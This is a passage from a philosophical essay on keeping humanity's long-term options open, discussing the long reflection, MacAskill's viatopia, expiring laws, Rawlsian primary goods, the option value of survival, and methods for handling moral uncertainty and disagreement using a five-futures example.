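Vetoes can also add up to a positive choice. If each community could veto every future it scores below 5, A would remove F2, F4 and F5, and B and C would remove F1. Only F3 would remain, though nobody had asked for the power to choose a single future. Yudkowsky's lower requirement for prevention makes sense for one narrow danger, but it should rise with the number of exclusions.

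To know that informed people would rule out F4, we would have to find that they do so across different orders of argument, conditions of reflection and starting groups. Ten sets of facts can be presented in 3,628,800 orders, but researchers could learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose they had a model of one person that they could restart before presenting each order. If more than 1 per cent of orders led her to keep F4, the chance that 300 random orders would all lead her to reject it would be less than 5 per cent. Living people can hear an argument for the first time only once, so an experiment with them would have to assign different orders to different people at random and compare the groups.

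Researchers could do that now for reflection lasting hours or months, and it would be worth doing, but they would need the models to cover fifty years. Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and that avoiding such detail could bias the results. Researchers would also need to check the models against people who had reflected for fifty years under those conditions, and no such people exist. Even a flawless run of 300 orders would cover only the ten sets of facts somebody chose, and adding an eleventh, about how D lost the valley, might change the result.

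## Aiming for a society that can decide later

If people actually spent fifty years reflecting, nobody would need to model what they would conclude. Some philosophers therefore want people today to put off choosing among futures and to leave their successors safe, well informed and free to choose. People who took this advice would try to build a society that could still reach any of F1, F2 and F3.

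### Ten thousand years of debate

The best-known version of the proposal is the long reflection, which the philosopher William MacAskill described in interviews from 2018 and Toby Ord made central to *The Precipice*. In Ord's account, humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then carry out the reflection, and only afterwards set about achieving humanity's potential.

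Risk has to stay low because, as the forum post *What is existential security* points out, even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, compared with a 99 per cent chance if the yearly risk were one in a million.

MacAskill argues for waiting by pointing to past moral mistakes. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he notes that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally committed. Later generations will probably find errors just as bad in our views, so MacAskill wants people to look for those errors before they do anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. He has imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and on another occasion suggested a million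 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its history as seven hours are of an 80-year life.

Until the debate is over, people would commit only to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and more time. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. He would let AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgements to people, who might gradually hand some of them over to AI.

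MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) adds some detail, which the forum critique *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length. He wants a variety of cultures and fairly free migration, because when people move to another society, that is some evidence that it is better for them. He also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting the population of each country.

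### A waystation

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) describes a transitional society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He calls this society viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". A long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill compares viatopia to education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do, and to the high ground that lost travellers look for before they choose a direction.

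MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have designed perfect societies that their descendants found appalling, and he expects our descendants would think the same of ours. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in that method but doubts that it is adequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. He expects many huge problems to arrive together. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up and cure diseases sooner or slow it down and gain time to coordinate.

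The piecemeal reformer and the viatopian would often do the same things, since both want fewer wars and better medicine. They would disagree when a quick gain would remove a later option, as might happen if one country could get rich by claiming the asteroids.

MacAskill gives a provisional list of "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. The list contains material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. To help a society choose its direction, he adds that it should keep a wide variety of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and people should be able to turn what they value into decisions. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

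The definition doesn't specify what counts as "near-best", but an earlier essay series, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), does. It treats the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future as one with at least 90 per cent of that value. If we take each community's favourite in the five-futures example as its best feasible future, a near-best future must score at least 9 for A, 8.1 for B and 6.3 for C. Only F1 qualifies for A, and only F2 for B and C. F3, which all three communities accept at a pass mark of 5, is near-best for none of them.

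Percentages also depend on where we set zero. F3 has 86 per cent of the value of F2 for C if we measure from the bottom of C's scale, but only 50 per cent if we measure from extinction, which C scores at 5. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors concedes another drawback of percentages: a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value can sound barren when it may not be.

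MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to fill in these scores now, and people can often prepare for a journey before they know where it will end. But someone has to judge along the way whether society is still "on track". If birth rates fell and interest in space faded, A would say that society had gone off course, while B would say it was making progress.

### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay in MacAskill's series, lists practical measures for keeping options open. He warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

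Some proposals are meant to prevent a dictatorship. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier controls it all. Other proposals would delay the settlement of space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that seized the solar system's resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. States could agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the Earth's. They could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks a new treaty might include this condition without much resistance, since hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

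MacAskill would also like to slow any "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Governments could require safety tests for AI used in AI research, or agree to cap the number of chips or power stations built each year. He admits countries would be tempted to cheat, but he thinks most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months.

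Temporary commitments are the measure that best fits the idea of deciding later. Any major new law or institution would lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renewed it. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law should expire once most of the adults who made it would be dead. Using mortality tables, he calculated that this would take 19 years. Madison replied that a government with an expiry date would command less respect and might leave the country without a government for a time.

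MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks expiry dates would be especially useful for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own space.

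Expiry works better for restrictions than for permissions. People can pass a new ban on settlement if the old one lapses, but settlers will still be on Mars after their 20-year permit lapses, and those bound for other stars may be out of reach. A policy of temporary laws is also hard to reconcile with the last condition for viatopia, that nobody should be able to overturn its structures easily. MacAskill could answer that a society should entrench its way of making decisions and let the decisions themselves expire. Constitutions already do roughly this, and people argue about them because a way of making decisions can favour one side as much as any law can.

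### Goods that suit some lives better than others

MacAskill takes the idea of primary goods from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it or what they will want from life. To compare shares fairly, they need a list of primary goods, which Rawls assumes everyone wants, whatever their aims. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He also counts health and intelligence, but calls them natural primary goods because institutions don't distribute them directly.

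Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are not equally useful for every plan of life. They help someone who can pursue her aims on her own, but do less for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. Adina Schwartz went further the same year, arguing that a bigger share of a "primary" good could be a loss for some people. Her example was a socialist who finds fulfilment in work and believes that more than a modest amount of wealth would make her life worse.

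Rawls replied that nobody has to take all the wealth she is entitled to, and that people who want a communal life are free to form associations. Later he changed the basis of the list from what everyone happens to want to what citizens need to be free and equal, able to act fairly and to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. He also accepted that no society has room for every way of life and that some will decline even under just institutions, which he did not think made those institutions unfair. He aimed to avoid favouring any permissible way of life, without promising that all would do equally well.

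The same objection applies more strongly to MacAskill's list. Peace helps both A and B, but abundance and technology help A much more, because expanding into space takes enormous amounts of both, while B needs only enough to live on and keep the valley as it is. Even very low catastrophic risk is a doubtful benefit for C if catastrophes include painless extinction, which C scores only just below the future it expects.

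A society could have every good on the list and still leave B worse off. The first row below gives the probabilities we used for the settlement treaty before anyone signed it. In both versions of viatopia, permanent authority (F4) and extinction (F5) become far less likely, and the other three futures stay reachable.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | Expected score for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
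| Today | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Viatopia that favours no future | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Viatopia that draws people into space | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

All three communities gain from the first version, so they could support it without agreeing on anything else. In the second, abundance and cheap rockets make F1 much more likely, and both B and C would have been better off if nothing had changed. MacAskill's description fits both versions, so B has good reason to ask which one he means before supporting it.

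Rawls's first reply doesn't help here, because although a woman can turn down part of her own income, B can't turn down living in a world where its neighbours have starships. His second reply works only if people accept that everyone should be able to revise their idea of a good life. Viatopia comes close to requiring this, because it is meant to encourage people to reflect on their values. The philosopher Eric Schliesser had already objected to a similar hope in *What We Owe the Future*, that "morally exploratory" values should guide the future. His *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) distinguishes keeping a plurality of values from accepting deep moral disagreement, which also means tolerating closed-minded people and people who don't want to take moral risks. If B's elders want their grandchildren to receive the tradition without questioning it, viatopia would work against them.

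Schliesser also thinks MacAskill presumes to legislate for humanity without authorisation from living or future people. MacAskill has proposed no coercion, and anyone may publish a plan for the world. The criticism would be stronger if a government or an AI company adopted the plan.

Rawls's last reply is more useful to MacAskill. No intermediate society could serve A and B equally, so viatopia is not especially at fault for failing to do so. MacAskill can add that a rich society could still choose F2, whereas a poor one could never reach F1, so abundance leaves more options open than poverty does. This is the best case for putting abundance on the list, and it holds as long as the rich society could bring itself to choose F2. Martin Krieger's plastic trees are a reason to doubt that it could, since people who grow up with abundance may never want anything else.

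### The option to stop

Keeping options open also gives people a reason to avoid extinction even if they aren't sure that the future will be good. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it, which extinction would destroy. People who survive can still end humanity later if they conclude that they should, but extinction can't be reversed. C, which barely prefers its expected future to extinction, might find this persuasive.

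Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, divides the argument into premises and looks for the weak one. An option is worth a lot when we don't know whether we'll need it, can't get it back once it's lost, and will be able to act on what we learn in the meantime. Human survival clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only if later people can change the course of the future and would want to if it looked bad. Rozendal points out that a society with the power and the will to do this would probably have a good future anyway. The futures people fear most are those in which someone has great power but no wisdom, or in which nobody can coordinate.

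The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* brings together several other writers who had reached the same conclusion. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of what is bad in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Lukas Gloor notes that nobody fears a world run by careful, compassionate thinkers the most.

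Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and that, of 100 equally likely futures in which humanity survives, 60 are worth 10 each and 40 are worth −20 each. The average is −2, so survival looks slightly worse than extinction. Now suppose that in half of the 100 futures people are wise and powerful enough to recognise a bad future and end it, which raises its value to 0.

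| Wise societies among the 60 good futures | Wise societies among the 40 bad futures | Chance that people end a bad future | Average value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100% | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 50% | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 5% | −1.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | −2 |

If wisdom were unrelated to how the future goes, we would be in the second row, and the option to stop would make survival worth choosing. Rozendal's argument implies that we are near the bottom, although every row has 50 wise societies.

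The option can also do harm. In the fourth row, the option raises the average by 0.4, but if people in five of the good futures ended them by mistake, the average would fall by 0.5, which would more than cancel that gain. Rozendal considers a related danger, that a small group might destroy humanity when its prospects were excellent. He concludes that the option value of survival is neither clearly positive nor large.

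His conclusion matters most to people who are pessimistic about the future. If the bad futures were worth −10 instead of −20, survival would have an average value of 2 even without the option to stop, and nobody would need the argument. Gloor, who takes pessimistic views seriously, still gives the option some weight. Even wise descendants could discover something that changes their view of the risks, and some dangers would remain for them to deal with. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* recommends putting some effort into making the future better if people survive, rather than recommending extinction.

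The objection is also narrower than that title suggests, as one of the post's readers complained. It concerns surviving in order to keep the option of ending civilisation later. Someone who wants to keep both F1 and F2 open needs later people to choose well between two ways of continuing civilisation, not to end it.

Another reader raised a problem with all these options. Keeping options open makes most sense when they are your own, and humanity is a very different agent from any one person. A machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might first take time to reflect on whether they should be green or blue, but that shouldn't reassure the rest of us. C similarly worries that a society with A's values might reflect for centuries on how to settle the galaxy without ever seriously asking whether to settle it.

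### Would better arguments win?

MacAskill himself doubts that good arguments have much influence at present. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the pull of what is morally right "a weak force" among the many that act on culture, and presented the long reflection as a way to let that force guide people before they lock anything in. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a forum post from February 2026, gives the discouraging example of factory farming, which began without anyone consulting moral philosophers.

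A long pause might not fix this. According to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, lack of time to think is a smaller problem than people being bad at philosophy and not realising how bad they are. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that a pause could even make people think worse. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, and in a static society those penalties would largely disappear. Without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. The post acknowledges that this assumes a harsh version of the long reflection, one that stops economic growth as well as space settlement, which MacAskill doesn't clearly propose.

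Its criticism of migration as a test is stronger. Suppose one society raises many children and another, slightly more pleasant, raises none. If the first society's children keep moving to the second, the second will look better, though it could not exist without the first. A limit on each country's population would weaken the test further, because people could not move to the most attractive countries once those countries were full.

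### Who ends the pause?

Like Cremer and Kemp, Felix Stocker doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people could reach safety without first settling questions they meant to leave for later. He argues that completely removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government, and whether to have one is the sort of question people would want to reflect on first. Whether to improve human intelligence so that we reflect better is another such question. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* draws the general lesson that if every reduction in risk closes off some moral options, it may make little sense to finish one stage before starting the next.

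Stocker also doubts that people could sustain the pause. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, each of which would have to give up benefits for descendants it would never meet. Any group that expected a large reward for reaching the galaxy first would be tempted to leave early, and others would be tempted to leave before it did. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. There may also be no single answer to find, since some good ways of life exclude one another.

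The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, that the pause would never end. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) points out that within a few decades, small choices often add up to social changes so deep that reversing them would be too difficult or expensive. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far closer control of ordinary life than preventing nuclear war would. Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules would give humanity existential security, but Hanson replies that a pause on irreversible change would need an actual world government. He argues that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal, and that if ending the pause took a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

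Readers debated his post in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One suggested that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as reversing them remained possible in principle. Another replied that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if we ignore how hard it would be to reverse. So someone has to decide how hard a change must be to undo before it is forbidden during the pause. The person who started the discussion accepted that an endless pause was a worrying possibility but still preferred it to AI destroying humanity. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't make the pause a good way to keep options open, because a permanent pause would be hard to tell apart from F4.

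Vetoes could make the pause extremely long even if almost everyone wanted it to end. Suppose a hundred groups vote every twenty years, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of voting to end the pause. If all hundred must agree, the chance of ending it at any one vote is about one in 38,000, and the pause will last about 750,000 years on average. If instead the pause expires unless all hundred renew it, and each group is 90 per cent likely to vote for renewal, it will almost certainly end at the first vote. Real groups influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the rule for handling disagreement could still matter more than the groups' opinions. Whoever writes that rule at the start would have more power over the result than most of the people who reflect.

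A majority vote would avoid both extremes, but somebody would first have to decide who may vote, which is the boundary problem again. B would also expect to lose if A's population grew faster. Fixing a date in advance would avoid the vote, but whoever chose the date would have to guess how long the moral philosophy would take. The people doing the reflecting could also announce when they had finished, but they might keep going because they enjoy the work, and Stocker asks why anyone would want to stop after 10,000 years of collective philosophy.

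Some people would rather not have the whole world follow one timetable. Charbel Raphael, replying to the viatopia essay, proposes many small experiments with different kinds of society, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture that sets no destination. He thinks the shared culture is the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design, though he cites the United Nations Charter as a case where people did design them. Small experiments would suit F3, and B could run one in its valley, but they would not protect B from an experiment elsewhere that sent settlers to the stars.

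Ord's wording suggests a more gradual end to the reflection. He wants humanity to be confident of the broad shape of its aims before each bold and possibly irreversible step, so people could approve one step at a time without ever declaring the reflection finished. Mistakes would be smaller than with a single vote on the future. But Hanson's point about small choices still applies, because B might approve settlements on Mars one at a time and find after the fortieth that most of its grandchildren had moved there.

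## Combining or dividing futures among rival moral views

People who plan to answer the big questions later must still decide some things now, such as whether to license the next settlement on Mars. A, B and C would judge that licence by three different standards. They could argue until they agree on one, or accept that all three will count and look for a way to combine them.

The simplest rules use only the communities' lists of acceptable futures. At a pass mark of 5, keeping every future that any community accepts gives F1, F2, F3 and F5. Keeping only those that all three accept gives F3, and keeping those that a majority accepts gives F2 and F3. Each result would change if a would-be ruler who accepts only permanent authority (F4) joined as a fourth party. He would add F4 under the first rule, empty the list under the second, and remove F2 under majority rule, since two parties out of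 four are not a majority. The lists also omit how strongly each party feels, which more elaborate methods try to include.

### Betting on moral theories

Most of those methods were meant for one person who is unsure which moral view is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that she should handle her doubts much as she handles doubts about the weather. When she decides whether to pack a raincoat, she considers how likely rain is and how much she would mind getting wet.

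In the moral case, she gives each theory a credence, which is her degree of confidence that it is true. She then works out how choiceworthy each option would be if that theory were true, meaning how strong her reasons for taking it would be, all things considered. Finally she picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × CWᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory.

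If a woman treats the outlooks of A, B and C as three theories and has equal credence in each, she can add up the scores, which again puts F3 first with 19. If her credence is 0.6 in A's outlook and 0.2 in each of the others, F1 comes first with 7.0, against 6.2 for F3. When she divides the rest of her credence evenly between B and C, F2 leads if her credence in A's outlook is below about 27 per cent, F3 leads from there up to 50 per cent, and F1 leads above that.

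She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, reject this approach, known as "My Favourite Theory", because they think the stakes matter as well as the probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, it seems reckless to ignore the 40 per cent.

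Following a favourite theory also makes the choice depend on how people count theories. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the woman would follow A's view and choose F1. If she then noticed that A's view comes in two versions with the same scores and gave each 0.2, her favourite would be B's view or C's, and she would choose F2 without having changed her mind. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem, since the credences in the two versions add up to the original 0.4.

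### Whose units?

As the example of tripling A's scores showed, adding the views' scores makes sense only if a point means the same for A as for C. If A's scores were multiplied by ten, F1 would beat F3 by 105 to 73 even with equal credences.

Gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, but Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt that moral theories share a common unit of value. On a strict theory of duties, acts are either permitted or forbidden, while on some versions of utilitarianism they are only better or worse than one another. It is hard to see how many utilitarian points a forbidden act should lose. MacAskill and his co-authors think a universal scale may exist, and other philosophers deny it.

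Even on a common scale, a theory that hardly anyone believes could decide the outcome if its numbers were large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, with a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under a theory of strict duties, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000, because going left means abandoning someone in plain sight. The robot's designers give the utilitarian theory a credence of 0.99 and the theory of strict duties 0.01. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

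One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread. If we rescale each community's scores to run from 0 for its worst future to 1 for its best, F2 beats F3 by 2.20 to 2.13. F2 gains because C's original scores run only from 3 to 7, so the rescaling stretches them most. If we add a sixth future that all three communities score at 0, C's range widens and F3 moves ahead by 2.23 to 2.20, even though nobody would choose the added future.

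Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that are not clearly inferior. F4, F5 and the sixth future are worse than F3 for every community, so we would leave them out, and F2 would stay in front whether or not the sixth was on the list. That makes the method steadier but doesn't show that C's scores needed stretching, because C may think these futures differ less in value than A and B suppose.

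Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their credence-weighted median score. With equal credences, F2 has a median of 7 and F3 has 6, and multiplying A's scores by ten leaves F2 in first place. They prove that this method is never fanatical on their definition, but it avoids fanaticism by ignoring extreme scores, so F2 would still win if A scored it at −1,000.

### A parliament in one head

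Bostrom (2009) suggested picturing rival moral theories as parties in a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. He called the metaphor "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made it more precise by using proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives a minority something to bargain with, whereas under majority rule delegates with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else.

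Suppose A, B and C have equal numbers of delegates. If nobody bargains, A's delegates vote for F1 and the others for F2, so F1 has a one-in-three chance. The expected scores are 4.7 for A, 6.7 for B and 5.7 for C. All three would do better with F3, which gives them 6, 7 and 6 for certain, so they have reason to agree on it.

If A has 60 per cent of the delegates and the others have 20 per cent each, F1 has a 60 per cent chance and the three parties' expected scores are 6.8, 4.8 and 4.6. A's delegates would now turn down F3 alone, but they would accept a 30 per cent chance of F1 with a 70 per cent chance of F3, which raises the expected scores to 7.2, 5.5 and 5.1.

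It is less clear that anyone should draw lots over such things. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a bystander who could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. She is 90 per cent confident that this would be seriously wrong and 10 per cent confident that she should do it. Drawing lots would give the man a one-in-ten chance of being pushed. Newberry and Ord think that what someone may do shouldn't depend on a random draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about the lottery, with one finding it plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive".

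They consider a version in which the delegates bargain as though the lottery were real, and the person then does whatever has the best chance of winning. In our example she would choose F3. But A's delegates accepted the deal for its 30 per cent chance of F1, and without that chance they get 6, less than the 6.8 they had before bargaining. If A were a real community, it could fairly say that she had cheated it, though this hardly matters if the delegates only represent one woman's doubts.

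Newberry and Ord also show that other methods for handling moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules. This helps in comparing the methods, but someone still has to choose the rules.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and imagine the theories bargaining as people do over a contract. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the fallback for every party. Among the eligible options, the solution is the one that maximises

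Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

where uᵢ(a) is party i's score for option a, dᵢ is its score for the fallback, and pᵢ is the credence in its view. If the credences are equal, we can leave out the exponents and multiply the gains. With extinction as the fallback, the results are as follows.

| Future | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 2 | −2 | not eligible |
| F2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |
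| F3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 42 |
| F4 | 4 | 1 | −1 | not eligible |

F3 wins, and C vetoes F1 because C ranks it below extinction. Multiplying A's scores by ten would raise the products to 360 and 420 but leave the order unchanged, so nobody has to decide how many of A's points equal one of C's. Multiplying gains also favours sharing them evenly. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of only 12.

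But someone has to choose the fallback, because nothing in particular happens when one person's theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available score on each view, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. The choice can matter more than the credences. With extinction as the fallback, a woman who gave C's view a credence of only 0.001 still couldn't choose F1 outright. Bargaining is therefore not immune to fanaticism, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is somewhat less prone to it than expected choiceworthiness is. If A could launch its ships without anyone's permission, the fallback would be F1 itself, and F1 would go ahead because no other future is as good for A.

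Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to how the method treats chance and separate decisions. A coin toss between F2 and F3 gives expected gains of 4, 8 and 1.5, with a product of 48, so it beats both F2 and F3 and the formula counts the gamble as a compromise. For a donor torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals, the formula supports dividing the money, but it rates tossing a coin for the whole amount just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

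The other objection involves Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she bargains over each choice separately, the method has her toss a coin both times. If she considers them together, it has her refrain from killing and spend the money on extinction risk, so each theory prevails on the choice that matters more to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that her answer shouldn't depend on how she groups her decisions, and they tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

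Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider together whatever choices she can make together at the time. This is sensible advice for her, though communities can fight over which choices to group. B has little to offer A in a negotiation about the valley alone, but if they also negotiate about the asteroids, each side can concede where it cares less.

### One person's doubts and other people's convictions

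In *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2021) distinguish theories of what an individual should do when unsure about morality from public reason liberalism, which is about how a society should handle reasonable disagreement. Like Larmore, public reason liberals want the state to justify what it does to all reasonable people. Someone acting on her own moral doubts doesn't have to justify her actions in terms of the theories she rejects.

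Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a theory for individuals, because it starts from one person's confidence in each moral view. Szabo and colleagues adapt it for a society by keeping the arithmetic but weighting each theory by how much support it has. One person's confidence of 0.6 in group A's view might fall to 0.1 after a good argument. If 0.6 is instead A's share of the population, the group can raise it by having more children, which is no evidence that its view is right.

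People, unlike hypotheses, can also have complaints. If the woman overrules her doubts and chooses F1, she may be mistaken, but she hasn't treated C's theory unfairly. Members of C would have to live in the future the others chose, or watch their children do so. They could object that they had no say, as B could if A closed off F2 without asking.

The parliament and the bargaining model are easier to apply to real groups, since philosophers took both ideas from them. Communities can elect delegates, and they face a real fallback if talks fail. But that fallback reflects power as well as justice. It depends on what A and B can each do alone, so a community with ships, money or weapons starts ahead, whereas the woman bargaining in her head can pick a fallback that seems fair to all her theories. A fair result would need some limit on what A may do if talks fail, and the bargaining formula does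 not supply one.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The three communities may not need to combine their scores, because they already agree that F3 is worth keeping. A might keep F3 because some communities there will settle other planets, B because it will be one of the communities there, and C because small communities that watch one another allow less cruelty.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls called a similar kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith, so each tolerated the other only while it couldn't win. In an overlapping consensus, a group keeps supporting the principles even if it becomes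 strong enough to ignore them. Rawls had in mind the basic principles of a constitutional democracy, and he expected agreement only among reasonable views.

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less ambitious kind of agreement, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. Rawls looked for principles that people could share, but Sunstein thought people who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular case and leave the justification open. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for example, although some believe we have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope for new medicines. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about a UNESCO meeting on human rights in the 1940s. When someone was surprised that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the participants answered that they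 agreed on condition that nobody asked them why.

The agreement on F3 is closer to Sunstein's idea, since A, B and C share a verdict but no principle. They can keep F3 open on that basis for a long time, but they would have difficulty when a question came up that the verdict didn't cover. Suppose one of the communities in F3 began breeding animals for food on a huge scale. A might accept this if the animals' lives were good on the whole, while C might conclude that F3 was no longer acceptable. They would also have to decide how large a community may grow before the others are separate only in name.

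Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives more general reasons to expect such agreements to weaken. People with very different ideals agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom, largely because these help with almost any aim. As technology improves, they will be able to pursue their aims directly. Someone who equates a good life with pleasure and someone who equates it with getting what you want would both cure malaria. But with enough control over people's minds, the first might create a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have few wants left to satisfy.

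People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But this case also gives some grounds for hope, since it shows that people can come to believe in an arrangement they first accepted under pressure. Rawls thought a truce might grow into a consensus in much the same way.

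Better technology would strain the agreement on F3 even if nobody's principles changed. If new discoveries made F1 worth 100 to A while F3 stayed at 6, A could still call F3 acceptable, but would give up 94 points by choosing it, up from 4.

### Keeping Earth and using the rest

F1 and F2 exclude each other only if the whole world has to follow one course. If people could settle the stars and leave Earth largely as it is, A and B might each get most of what they want.

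In a 2015 paper, Toby Ord gave the name "moral trade" to exchanges that each side thinks make the world better. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and in return Annie stops littering. Trade can also stop people from cancelling out one another's efforts. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between the view that creating happy people is good and the view that creating anyone is wrong. Giving all her money to a fertility charity would score 10 on the first view and −10 on the second. Giving it to a contraception charity would reverse those scores, and giving it to a charity that provides malaria nets would score 3 on both. Dividing the money between fertility and contraception would score 0 on both views because the donations cancel out. The nets are therefore better than the split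 on both views, although neither view ranks them first.

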